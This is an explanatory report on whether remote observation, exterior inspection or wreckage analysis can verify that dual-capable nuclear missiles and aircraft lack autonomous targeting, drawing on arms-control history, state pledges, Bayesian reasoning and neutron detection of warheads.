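# Can inspection verify that a nuclear-capable missile or aircraft lacks autonomous targeting?

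## What would have to be verified

Some missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Arms control specialists call them dual-capable delivery systems. One example is China's DF-26, a road-mobile ballistic missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. Someone watching the launcher cannot easily tell which kind of warhead is on board. Another is the American F-35A, a fighter that normally carries conventional bombs and missiles. In 2023 the US Air Force also certified it to drop the B61-12 nuclear bomb.

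Payload ambiguity is an observer's inability to tell which weapon a system carries, and it can matter within seconds. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile had a nuclear warhead, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

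An observer also cannot see what a weapon's software can do. Software already steers these systems, and on some weapons it can also select targets. Autonomous targeting means selecting or changing a target after launch or take-off without a human choosing that target. It does not include following a route to a target that a human has fixed. The question is whether an outside party could confirm that a given dual-capable missile or aircraft is incapable of autonomous targeting.

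An outside party can inspect a missile or aircraft at three levels of access. Remote observation means watching by satellite, radar or signals interception without entering the other state's sites. In an exterior inspection, inspectors stand beside the missile or aircraft and examine it by eye or instrument, but do not open it. With limited internal access, the host opens agreed components, connections or code and keeps the rest closed. Each step requires the host to give up more secrecy, and states took these steps slowly. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a history and handbook for negotiators, reports that the first US–Soviet missile agreements, in 1972, relied on remote observation alone. On-site inspection of missiles came fifteen years later. No US–Soviet or US–Russian treaty ever gave one side's inspectors access to the other's guidance software.

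### Four functions

People use "autonomy" to describe at least four functions of a nuclear or dual-capable force, and an inspector would have to distinguish between them.

A head of government or a commander decides whether to launch. The equipment that supports this decision, such as early-warning sensors, planning software and communications, is mostly in command posts and not in the missile. AI could do harm there. Su and colleagues describe automation bias, in which operators gradually come to mistake a machine's suggestion for their own judgement. This is a serious worry, but inspectors could not detect it by taking a missile apart.

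Navigation keeps a missile or aircraft on course. A cruise missile may do this by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map, and an aircraft does it with an autopilot. A missile that steers around an air-defence battery and then continues to the place its crew chose is still only navigating, however sophisticated its software.

Target selection is the choice of the object or place to strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards selecting and attacking targets as the critical functions of a weapon, and has proposed that humans keep significant control over them. Selection often happens before launch, sometimes with software drawing up the options. If a planner approves one of those options, a human has chosen the target, at least formally, so the case falls outside autonomous targeting as defined above. Targeting is autonomous under that definition when software on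 board chooses the target after launch.

Retargeting in flight means giving a weapon a new target after launch. Operators of the later versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile can do this over a satellite link. Onboard software could in principle do it too, using the same memory and steering. An inspector who learned that a missile can change targets in flight would therefore still have to find out where the new target comes from before knowing whether the missile has autonomous targeting.

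A weapon can lack autonomous targeting even if no human controls it after launch, so checking for human control after launch would not be an adequate simpler test. Suppose a DF-26 crew loads the coordinates of an airfield and fires. The guidance computer measures the missile's acceleration and corrects its course while the motors burn. Then the motors stop, and the warhead coasts through space and falls on the airfield. Nobody steers the missile after launch, and it may be impossible to recall, but it has no autonomous targeting because a human chose the airfield and nothing on board can choose a different target.

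The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, is a small conventional drone that circles over an area, listens for radar transmissions and dives on a radar that it detects. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the specific radar, which they may not know exists. In both cases humans no longer control the weapon after launch, but the cases differ in whether someone chose the specific target beforehand.

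This is also why the phrase "human in the loop" needs care. Since 2012, the US Defense Department has used it for weapons that "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human "on the loop" can step in to stop an attack, but the weapon does not need human input to choose or strike a target. By the 2012 definition, the DF-26 aimed at an airfield has a human in the loop. Su and colleagues report that critics find the phrase misleading because it suggests continuous human contact from launch to impact, which technical and operational limits make nearly impossible.

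A treaty would have to settle some borderline cases. A crew might load five targets and leave the missile to choose among them based on its sensor data. A human would have approved all five, but software would make the final choice. Or a crew might order a strike on a particular ship, and the missile might find two similar ships near the expected position and have to choose between them. This second case could arise with the DF-26, which the Pentagon credits with a conventional role against ships as well as a nuclear and conventional role against targets on land, because a moving ship has no fixed coordinates to load. The same type of missile could therefore clearly lack autonomous targeting in one role and be a borderline case in another.

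Crewed aircraft are easier to verify in one respect. An F-35A's pilot can choose or confirm the target after take-off, and the B61-12 bomb steers itself only to the point it was given. This advantage disappears if the aircraft has no pilot or if it releases a conventional weapon that searches for targets itself.

### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Several governments have made promises about human control that seem at first to address autonomous targeting. Most of the wording in the table comes from a collection that the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, last reviewed in July 2026. The first entry is from France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for the August 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Employment" is the military term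 for use.

| Date | Who | Promise | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, UK, US | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear employment | The decision, and whatever "executing" includes |
| October 2022 | US | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to the President's decisions to start or end nuclear employment | The same |
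| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Weapons systems, without saying which |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| May 2026 | US | Repeats the 2022 promise, "in all cases" | As in 2022 |
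| 2026 | Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Nuclear forces in general |

France's 2026 report cited the joint promise of 2022. Britain had separately promised, in June 2022, to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. India's delegate repeated at the United Nations on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

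Most of these promises concern the first of the four functions, the decision to launch. This was deliberate, at least in Washington. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue in the Biden administration, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI* that the restriction was only ever about decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that people who think it bars AI from all nuclear command systems badly misread it. By his account, the restriction got into the 2022 review of US nuclear policy more or less because defence officials had more important disputes to deal with. His former colleague Pranay Vaddi described the Biden–Xi sentence as a win for diplomacy, since both governments put it in their records of the meeting, but said he would not call it an agreement.

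Two of the promises might cover more than decisions. China's 2025 white paper on arms control refers to weapons systems as well as decisions, though the word "relevant" lets Beijing choose which systems it means. The 2022 paper covers "executing" a nuclear decision as well as making it. A missile that chose its own target after launch would arguably be performing an action critical to executing the decision, and on that reading the three Western powers have already ruled it out. But the sentence can just as easily be read as covering only actions up to the launch order. Su and colleagues found that states had not yet specified which actions they mean to keep under human control.

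Dual-capable systems create a further gap because the promises apply to nuclear use, while the software belongs to a missile or aircraft that may carry a conventional weapon the next day. For advanced conventional weapons, the United States requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". So a state could give a dual-capable missile autonomous targeting for its conventional missions, promise never to switch it on for nuclear ones, and break no pledge in the table. An inspector who found the function would not have found a violation. Partly to close this loophole, Su and colleagues suggest that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might need to cover every dual-capable platform.

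In the most recent statement, on 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than earlier statements because it would cover conventional operations, but it is weaker in form because the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The wording would also allow missiles to pick their own targets, as long as a human was involved in launching the operation.

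In a joint declaration the same week, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the declaration set no time frame and contained no arms-control commitments.

None of the promises comes with agreed definitions or a means of checking. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, complained in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that there were no agreed definitions, rules or accountability mechanisms, and that the nuclear-weapon states had held no sustained discussions on putting the principle into practice. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control an important constraint but objected to writing "meaningful human control", "predictability" or "traceability" into international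 agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The parties would have to define targeting before any inspection, because an inspector cannot check a rule whose main term is undefined.

### What it would take to check

In arms control, verification means collecting and judging information to decide whether a state is keeping an agreement. Software engineers use the same word for proving that a program is correct, but arms control verification has never required proof. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who told the US Senate in 1988 that verification is effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it.

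Nitze's test tolerates small violations but requires timely detection, which suits weapons that take a long time to build. A state that wants a hundred extra missiles must manufacture, move and house them, and a few that slip past the inspectors change little. Software can spread much faster. Once engineers have written a targeting program for one type of missile, they can copy it to every missile of that type with compatible hardware, so a violation can extend to the whole force without first passing through a stage too small to matter. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that a state could upload a version containing autonomous attack soon after the inspectors had approved a clean one. However, a military would probably want to test such a program before trusting it with a nuclear weapon, and tests take time and may be visible. It is hard to say how much warning they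 would give, and it would differ between a missile new to this kind of software and one that already used much of it for navigation.

Most practical experience with nuclear arms inspections comes from three treaties. The INF Treaty, signed in 1987 and in force from 1988, eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and introduced on-site inspection of missile bases. It collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating. START I, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads by its counting rules, and its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed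 them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The two START treaties, like earlier agreements, mainly counted delivery vehicles. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the parties exchanged data on every limited item, tracked each one from its entry into the count until its elimination, and used inspections to check a sample. This method works for objects that someone can find, count and later watch being cut up, but a missile with autonomous targeting may be the same object as one without it.

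An inspector would also have to confirm that something is absent. The closest experience comes from nuclear safeguards, the system under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear material. For decades inspectors concentrated on whether states' declarations were correct, checking declared material at declared sites. In 1991 the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme exposed the limits of that approach, and the agency's members gave it wider access to look for undeclared activities. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors trying to establish that its account was complete had access "any time, anywhere". Showing that something was absent took far more access than confirming what was present, even though nuclear facilities and material leave more physical traces than a few thousand lines of code in a guidance computer.

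Such considerations probably explain why the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up, concluded in its 2021 final report that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". The Commission still urged the government to pursue technical means of verification. It also thought promises could be useful without them, and recommended that the nuclear powers affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

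Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, takes the opposite position in his title but a more qualified one in his text. He accepts that remotely controlled and autonomous weapons can be physically identical and differ only in their control software, and he expects armed forces to reject software inspection as too intrusive. He calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack autonomously, so he is close to the Commission on the narrow question of capability. He thinks an outside party can instead check how weapons were used. States would keep secure records of each attack and release them later, so that an international body could establish whether a human had controlled it. He adds that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible, but he thinks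 too many countries already own such vehicles to give them up.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which claim an inspector is supposed to confirm: that a weapon cannot choose its own targets, that it did not do so on a particular occasion, or that it lacks a visible feature it would need to attack at all. The difference matters for a dual-capable system because Altmann's records might be released months after the event. That could be soon enough to settle an argument about a conventional strike, but an audit would come too late to do much good after a nuclear one.

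## What can be seen from outside

Without opening a missile or aircraft, an outside party can study its shape, watch it fly, examine wreckage and read what its owner publishes. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists rules about externally observable features or behaviours as one way states might verify limits on military AI. A sign of autonomous targeting is useful only if it appears more often on systems that have the function than on systems that lack it, and most of the signs have another explanation that fits about as well.

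### Features of the airframe

A cockpit is the easiest feature to check. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that most armed uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily distinguish them from crewed ones. This does not help with missiles, since no missile has a cockpit. If an aircraft has no cockpit, a pilot may still be flying it from the ground. A cockpit also does not prove that a human is in control. In May 2024, AI software flew the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in a mock dogfight with US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard. The X-62 came within 1,000 feet of an F-16 with a human pilot, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

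A weapon that searches for targets must be able to sense them, so an inspector might look for a seeker. This sensor, usually in the nose, detects targets by radar, heat or visible light through a window or a special nose cone. But many weapons use a seeker to hit a target that a human has already chosen. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that a drone may use machine vision to steer itself during its final approach even when a human selects each target. A cruise missile's downward-looking sensor may be used only for navigation.

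Finding no outward-looking sensor would be more informative, because a missile without one cannot search for a ship or a radar. Such a missile could still switch between stored targets by some rule, so the finding would not rule out every kind of autonomous targeting. The inspector would also have to be sure that no sensor was hidden, which is difficult when a road-mobile missile travels in a closed launch canister.

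Antennas are harder to interpret. Kallenborn considers a recovered drone that seems unable to receive remote input strong evidence of autonomous operation. He is more cautious in The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?*, where he writes that an armed uncrewed platform without receivers or software for remote operation is "likely, but not necessarily" capable of autonomous strikes. The inference is reasonable for a drone that hunts moving targets, because if no human is guiding it by radio, software probably is. It fails for a ballistic missile such as a DF-26 aimed at an airfield, which needs no receiver after launch. An inspector would expect to find no receiver even on a missile that can only fly to a fixed target.

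A data link permits human control but does not prove that the software requires it. Nobody can tell from a Tomahawk's antenna whether the missile would wait for its operators to send a new target or choose one without them. Intercepting the signals may not help much either, because if they are encrypted, a command authorising a strike may look the same as a routine position report.

### Behaviour in flight

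Outside observers have a better chance of detecting autonomous targeting during tests. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a militarily potent autonomous weapon would probably need extensive testing under full autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to hide testing on that scale. Observers can monitor a test range with satellites, ships and radar. If a missile flew towards one target ship and then turned towards another, they would have good reason to suspect autonomous targeting.

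However, observers would rarely know which target the crew had loaded or whether an operator had sent a new one during the flight, so they usually could not tell whether a person or the software had chosen the target. The owner could also test the software in a simulator or on a different aircraft. Saalman describes a US Air Force project called VENOM that is modifying F-16s to test autonomous software while a pilot on board supervises. Someone watching those flights would learn that the United States is developing such software, but not whether it will ever install the software on an F-35. A modest change to a missile that already has a seeker might also need few additional flights.

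Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test. START I required each side to broadcast the telemetry from its ballistic missile tests, mostly without encryption, and to give the other side recordings. New START reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year. The data helped each side work out physical properties of the other's missiles, such as how much weight they could carry. Negotiators did not design the exchange to show how a guidance computer arrived at its aim point.

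A future treaty could require a missile to transmit the target its crew had loaded, its current aim point and the source of any change. If the aim point moved without a command from the ground, this would be strong evidence that something on board had selected the new one. Telemetry showing no such change would be much weaker evidence that the missile lacks autonomous targeting, because the host writes the software that produces the telemetry and could leave the autonomous program out of any flight that others will monitor. Nobody appears to have used telemetry to show that a weapon lacks autonomous targeting.

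Reaction speed is another possible sign. Altmann writes that a remotely controlled weapon loses seconds to communication delay and perhaps minutes while its operator thinks, whereas an autonomous one could react within seconds or fractions of a second. He and Kallenborn both suggest watching for reactions that are too fast for a human. But an operator may have approved the target earlier and set the weapon to wait for the right moment. A fast manoeuvre may also be meant to dodge an interceptor, which is navigation rather than targeting.

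Observers could also compare the number of weapons in the air with the number of people available to control them. Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that humans could individually control or coordinate hundreds of drones at once. Altmann would look for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could handle. Kallenborn acknowledges that an attacker can achieve a similar effect by giving each drone a fixed satellite-navigation route. The comparison is uninformative for ballistic missiles, which need no operators once in flight.

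Kallenborn gives some weight to whether drones adapt to events, since drones following fixed routes cannot. An observer of a nuclear-capable missile or aircraft would have to distinguish a change of route from a change of target. Saalman expects China's hypersonic glide vehicles to be likely candidates for AI that helps them evade interceptors. These vehicles manoeuvre on their way to the target, and such AI would change their route but not their target.

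Most of this behaviour would appear only in combat or a large exercise. Altmann proposes that states accept foreign observers at their manoeuvres, as European states already do under agreements on conventional forces. Observers would see more at an exercise, but only how the weapon behaves with the software the host has loaded for it. They would almost always see a dual-capable missile in its conventional role, and its owner could load different software for its nuclear role.

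### Wreckage and published evidence

Wreckage lets outsiders examine the inside of a weapon without its owner's consent. Kallenborn lists flight logs, altitude data, images and video among what investigators may recover from a drone, and organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the origins of components. Drone wreckage is much easier to obtain than wreckage from nuclear-capable missiles. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lose them in great numbers, while a DF-26 missile is likely to come down on its owner's test range. Military weapons may also encrypt their data or self-destruct.

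Investigators sometimes look for chips designed to run AI, but a weapon can meet this report's definition of autonomous targeting without one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Harpy entered service in the late 1980s and relied on simple tracking functions. It chose which radar to attack decades before anyone sold specialised AI chips. Kallenborn says that such a chip does not prove autonomy but that its absence would be strong evidence against it. Under the definition used here, its absence is weaker evidence than Kallenborn suggests.

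Even after an attack, it can be hard to establish what a weapon did. A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Ismael Demir, who headed Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in that way, though Kallenborn reports that he accepted Turkish platforms could have the technology for autonomous attack.

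Contracts, technical journals, training manuals and official statements can also provide evidence. A military has to fit a new kind of weapon into its doctrine, organisation and training, and some of that work leaves a public trace. Kallenborn points out that how much these traces help depends on how open the state is about them. They can also mislead, because researchers publish work that no weapon ever uses and companies have a commercial reason to describe ordinary software as AI.

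### What SIPRI found in open sources

Saalman's February 2026 survey is a useful test of how much open sources can establish. It draws on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports to identify where China, India and the United States may have put AI into nuclear or nuclear-related systems. The table gives its main findings for the systems most relevant here and the kind of source behind each.

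| System | What Saalman reports about AI | Kind of source cited |
|---|---|---|
| DF-26 missile | Pattern recognition "would" improve strikes on moving ships | A think tank's missile database |
| CJ-10 cruise missile, "purportedly" dual-capable | "Potentially" improves manoeuvring, targeting and stealth | An advocacy group's missile database |
| H-6N bomber | "May" have decision aids and software that combines sensor data | A news article about a different bomber, the H-20 |
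| B-52H bomber | Helps with maintenance, mission planning, sensors and communications | US Air Force news pages and trade press |
| F-35 fighter | Analyses data to improve aircraft readiness | The software supplier's own web page |
| X-62 VISTA test aircraft | Has flown the aircraft in mock combat | US Air Force and aviation magazines |

The evidence for the three Chinese systems is thin. In the executive summary, under a heading about AI in nuclear systems, Saalman writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26. In the body of the survey, Saalman says only that AI pattern recognition would improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. That is a reasonable judgement about what AI could do for a DF-26, but not a report that anyone has found AI in one. Saalman acknowledges that the exact nature of the AI is not always available.

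The American evidence is firmer, but most of it has nothing to do with choosing targets. Software improves the F-35's readiness, and small drones photograph the B-52's surface to help the ground crew maintain it. AI in mission planning is more relevant, but it works before take-off. The X-62, an experimental aircraft, shows that software can fly an aircraft and fight with it in a test, but its flights do not show what software the Air Force has put on its nuclear-capable fighters.

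The DF-26 entry comes closest to autonomous targeting. Software that can recognise a ship in a sensor image could, with a small addition, choose between two ships, but it could equally be used to keep the missile pointed at the ship its crew selected. The survey's word for the CJ-10, "targeting", might mean planning before launch, homing on a chosen object or choosing the object. Even an accurate report that a weapon has AI therefore does not show an inspector whether the weapon can choose its own target.

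A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the American Trident II missile, which is some evidence that it has none, because the United States publishes a great deal about its nuclear forces. China publishes much less, so a lack of reports about a Chinese missile is much weaker evidence. For India, the survey found signs of AI on the production line for the Agni and Prithvi missiles, which is no evidence about how they are guided. Saalman offers the survey as a starting point for talks on confidence-building, and it seems well suited to that, since a diplomat could use it to decide which systems to ask about.

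### One set of hardware, two programs

All these signs have the same problem, which is that identical hardware can run a program with or without autonomous targeting. Consider an armed drone with a camera, a computer and a radio link. The computer examines the camera's images and marks anything that looks like a missile launcher. One program sends the image to an operator and attacks only after receiving an authorisation code. The other attacks once the estimated probability that the object is a launcher is high enough. The second program could also send images to the operator, so that the drone's radio traffic looked normal.

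An inspector who watched a weapon wait for its operator's approval would learn little about whether it could attack without it. Gubrud and Altmann warn that if a weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets and needs only a human's approval to attack, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find something to attack) that may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission.

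Aircraft are becoming easier to modify in this way. The US Air Force's Fast Open X-Platform project, described in Saalman's survey, aims to let crews install apps directly onto an aircraft without changing the manufacturer's proprietary code. The apps are meant for tasks such as data analysis and training. But if an air force can add functions like this, a photograph of the aircraft cannot show which ones it has.

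AI in general leaves no obvious visible markers when it runs, according to Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also has no standard set of parts that would reveal its presence, because each system combines its own sensors, communications links and chips.

Sophisticated targeting needs good sensors and a powerful computer, so inspecting the hardware can rule it out on some old or simple weapons. A missile with no external sensor and a computer barely powerful enough to steer it could not search the sea for an aircraft carrier. But militaries want better sensors and computers for navigation and accuracy anyway. Gubrud and Altmann expected in 2013 that, on vehicles with sophisticated sensors and general-purpose computers, adding autonomous attack might require only new software. Hardware inspection is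 therefore least useful for modern systems, which are the ones most likely to worry an inspector.

### How much an observation should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, makes this limit exact. Let A mean that a missile has autonomous targeting, and let E be something an observer has seen. P(A) is the probability that the observer gave to A beforehand, called the prior. P(E | A) is the probability of seeing E if the missile has autonomous targeting, and P(E | not A) is the probability of seeing it if the missile does not. The observer's new estimate should be:

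P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)]

If E is equally likely either way, the two probabilities cancel and the new estimate equals the old one. Suppose an observer starts with a prior of 20% and then sees a data-link antenna, which 90% of missiles have whether or not they have autonomous targeting. The new estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.90 = 20%, the same as the prior.

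Now suppose the observer finds no seeker, which has a probability of 0.3 if the missile has autonomous targeting and 0.8 if it does not. Out of 100 missiles, 20 would have autonomous targeting, and 6 of those would show no seeker. Of the 80 without it, 64 would show none. So 6 of the 70 missiles with no visible seeker, or about 8.6%, would have autonomous targeting. The table adds two more cases. All its numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.

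| Observation | Probability if autonomous | Probability if not | Estimate after a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data-link antenna | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| No visible seeker | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.6% |
| An unexplained change of target in a test | 0.4 | 0.05 | 67% |
| No such change in the tests observed | 0.6 | 0.95 | 14% |

In this example, one suspicious test raises the estimate to 67%, but a clean set of tests lowers it only to 14%. Outside observation will often be lopsided in this way, because a state that has autonomous targeting can avoid displaying it, which makes not seeing it weak evidence of its absence. Outside observation is therefore more useful for deciding where to request an inspection than for clearing a weapon of suspicion.

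If a state learned that inspectors are reassured when they see no seeker, it could hide the seeker behind a cover. The probability of seeing no seeker on an autonomous missile might then rise from 0.3 to 0.8, the same as on any other missile, and the estimate would go back to 20%. Inspecting more missiles of the same design would not help, because they would all have the same cover.

Two governments could also draw different conclusions from the same observations. An observer who initially put the chance of autonomous targeting at 50% would still put it at 27% after finding no visible seeker. External signs are probably least persuasive to governments that distrust each other, which are also the most likely to want verification.

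Nuclear inspectors have often had better evidence. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. They cite inspectors' use of neutron measurements from warheads to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical, which seems overstated. The SS-25 was larger, and Help Net Security's article about their paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, says only that the missiles had an identical first stage. But an SS-25 canister could have hidden an SS-20, so inspectors still needed the measurement.

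The neutron reading was useful because one missile was likely to produce it and the other was unlikely to, and the Soviet Union could not easily change that. Changing a targeting program does not alter a missile's neutrons, weight or shape. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz think the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts everywhere to accept.

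They focus mainly on large AI models whose behaviour even their developers cannot fully predict. An engineer could understand a conventional guidance program more easily, but an inspector would need the host's permission to read it, whereas neutrons can be detected through a closed canister.

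## Telling a nuclear payload from a conventional one

Neutrons pass through a closed missile canister, so an inspector can learn something about the warhead inside without asking the host to open it. This could also help verify limits on autonomous targeting, because most promises about human control apply only to nuclear weapons. If a treaty banned autonomous targeting only on nuclear-armed missiles and aircraft, an inspector could clear a missile by showing that its warhead was conventional, without reading the missile's code. How useful this is depends on how reliably instruments can identify a payload and how long the result stays true.

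### Ambiguity before launch

When India fired its BrahMos missiles in 2025, Pakistan had to judge whether missiles already in flight carried nuclear warheads. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that mistakes about a payload before launch are probably more dangerous. Uncertainty before launch can last for weeks instead of minutes, so a government has time to consider many responses short of nuclear use and is more likely to try one. The danger also extends to more countries. As of 2020, only the United States and Russia could order a nuclear response before an incoming warhead exploded, but every nuclear-armed state had some means of seeing an adversary's bombers or launchers move.

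Acton calls mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one a false positive, and the reverse a false negative. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them to be conventional, and the US military planned an invasion on that basis. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a show of conventional force. North Korea called one of the flights a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", although the B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994 and could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

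Acton counts two kinds of weapon as ambiguous. Some can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and his 2020 list includes China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missiles. Others, such as China's DF-21, come in separate nuclear and conventional versions that look alike. Every American, Russian and Chinese aircraft with a nuclear role also has a conventional one.

The unit that operates a missile sometimes indicates its payload. China appears to keep its nuclear and conventional missile brigades apart, though their deployment areas may overlap. Russia seems to separate few of its ambiguous weapons by role. When analysts cannot tell which payload a weapon carries, leaders may assume it is nuclear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials treated two types of Soviet aircraft as nuclear-armed on little direct evidence. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War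 Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines the same mistake in a war where China deploys conventional DF-26 missiles, American intelligence takes them for nuclear ones, and Washington wrongly concludes that China has escalated.

A radiation inspection would probably not settle whether a missile carries a nuclear payload during a crisis. Inspectors need the host's consent and must stand close to the missile, and even the short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty allowed nine hours to bring the team to the site. Payload measurements are more useful for checking compliance with a peacetime rule.

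### What a warhead emits

All known nuclear weapons contain at least several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a study by American and Soviet physicists. Both metals are radioactive. The two kinds of radiation an instrument might detect from a few metres away are neutrons and gamma rays (high-energy photons).

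Most of the neutrons come from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without anything striking it. Weapon-grade plutonium is mainly the isotope plutonium-239, but about 6% of it is plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously far more often. A kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons a second, about 55,000 of them from the plutonium-240. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium emits about 1.6 a second. A neutron detector that easily finds a plutonium warhead may therefore miss a uranium one.

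Each isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, so a good detector can identify the isotope. But the dense metal in a warhead absorbs much of its gamma radiation, and how much escapes depends heavily on the warhead's design.

Real warhead designs are secret, so Fetter, Frolov and colleagues invented four models. Each has a hollow core of either 4 kilograms of plutonium or 12 kilograms of uranium. Around the core are a layer of beryllium, a heavy metal layer called a tamper, 10 centimetres of high explosive and an aluminium case. The tamper is either tungsten or depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment. The physicists calculated by computer how much radiation would reach the surface.

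| Core | Tamper | Neutrons per second leaving the warhead | Distance at which neutrons equal background | Same distance for gamma rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Tungsten | 30 | 0.2 m | Under 0.4 m |
| Uranium | Depleted uranium | 1,400 | 1.5 m | 3–20 m |
| Plutonium | Tungsten | 400,000 | 25 m | Under 0.6 m |
| Plutonium | Depleted uranium | 400,000 | 25 m | 2–15 m |

The figure for plutonium is easy to reproduce. Four kilograms of plutonium, emitting 56,000 neutrons per kilogram per second, produces 224,000 neutrons a second. Some of these neutrons cause further fissions, which nearly double the total to a little over 400,000.

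Farther away, the same neutrons spread over a larger sphere. If S is the number leaving the warhead each second and r is the distance in metres, the flux through each square metre is:

flux = S ÷ (4πr²)

At 10 metres, the warhead's 400,000 neutrons per second are spread over a sphere with an area of about 1,257 square metres, so the flux is about 318 neutrons per square metre per second. Cosmic rays produce a natural background of about 50 at sea level, so the warhead's signal is about six times the background. At 25 metres the signal falls to about 51, roughly equal to the background.

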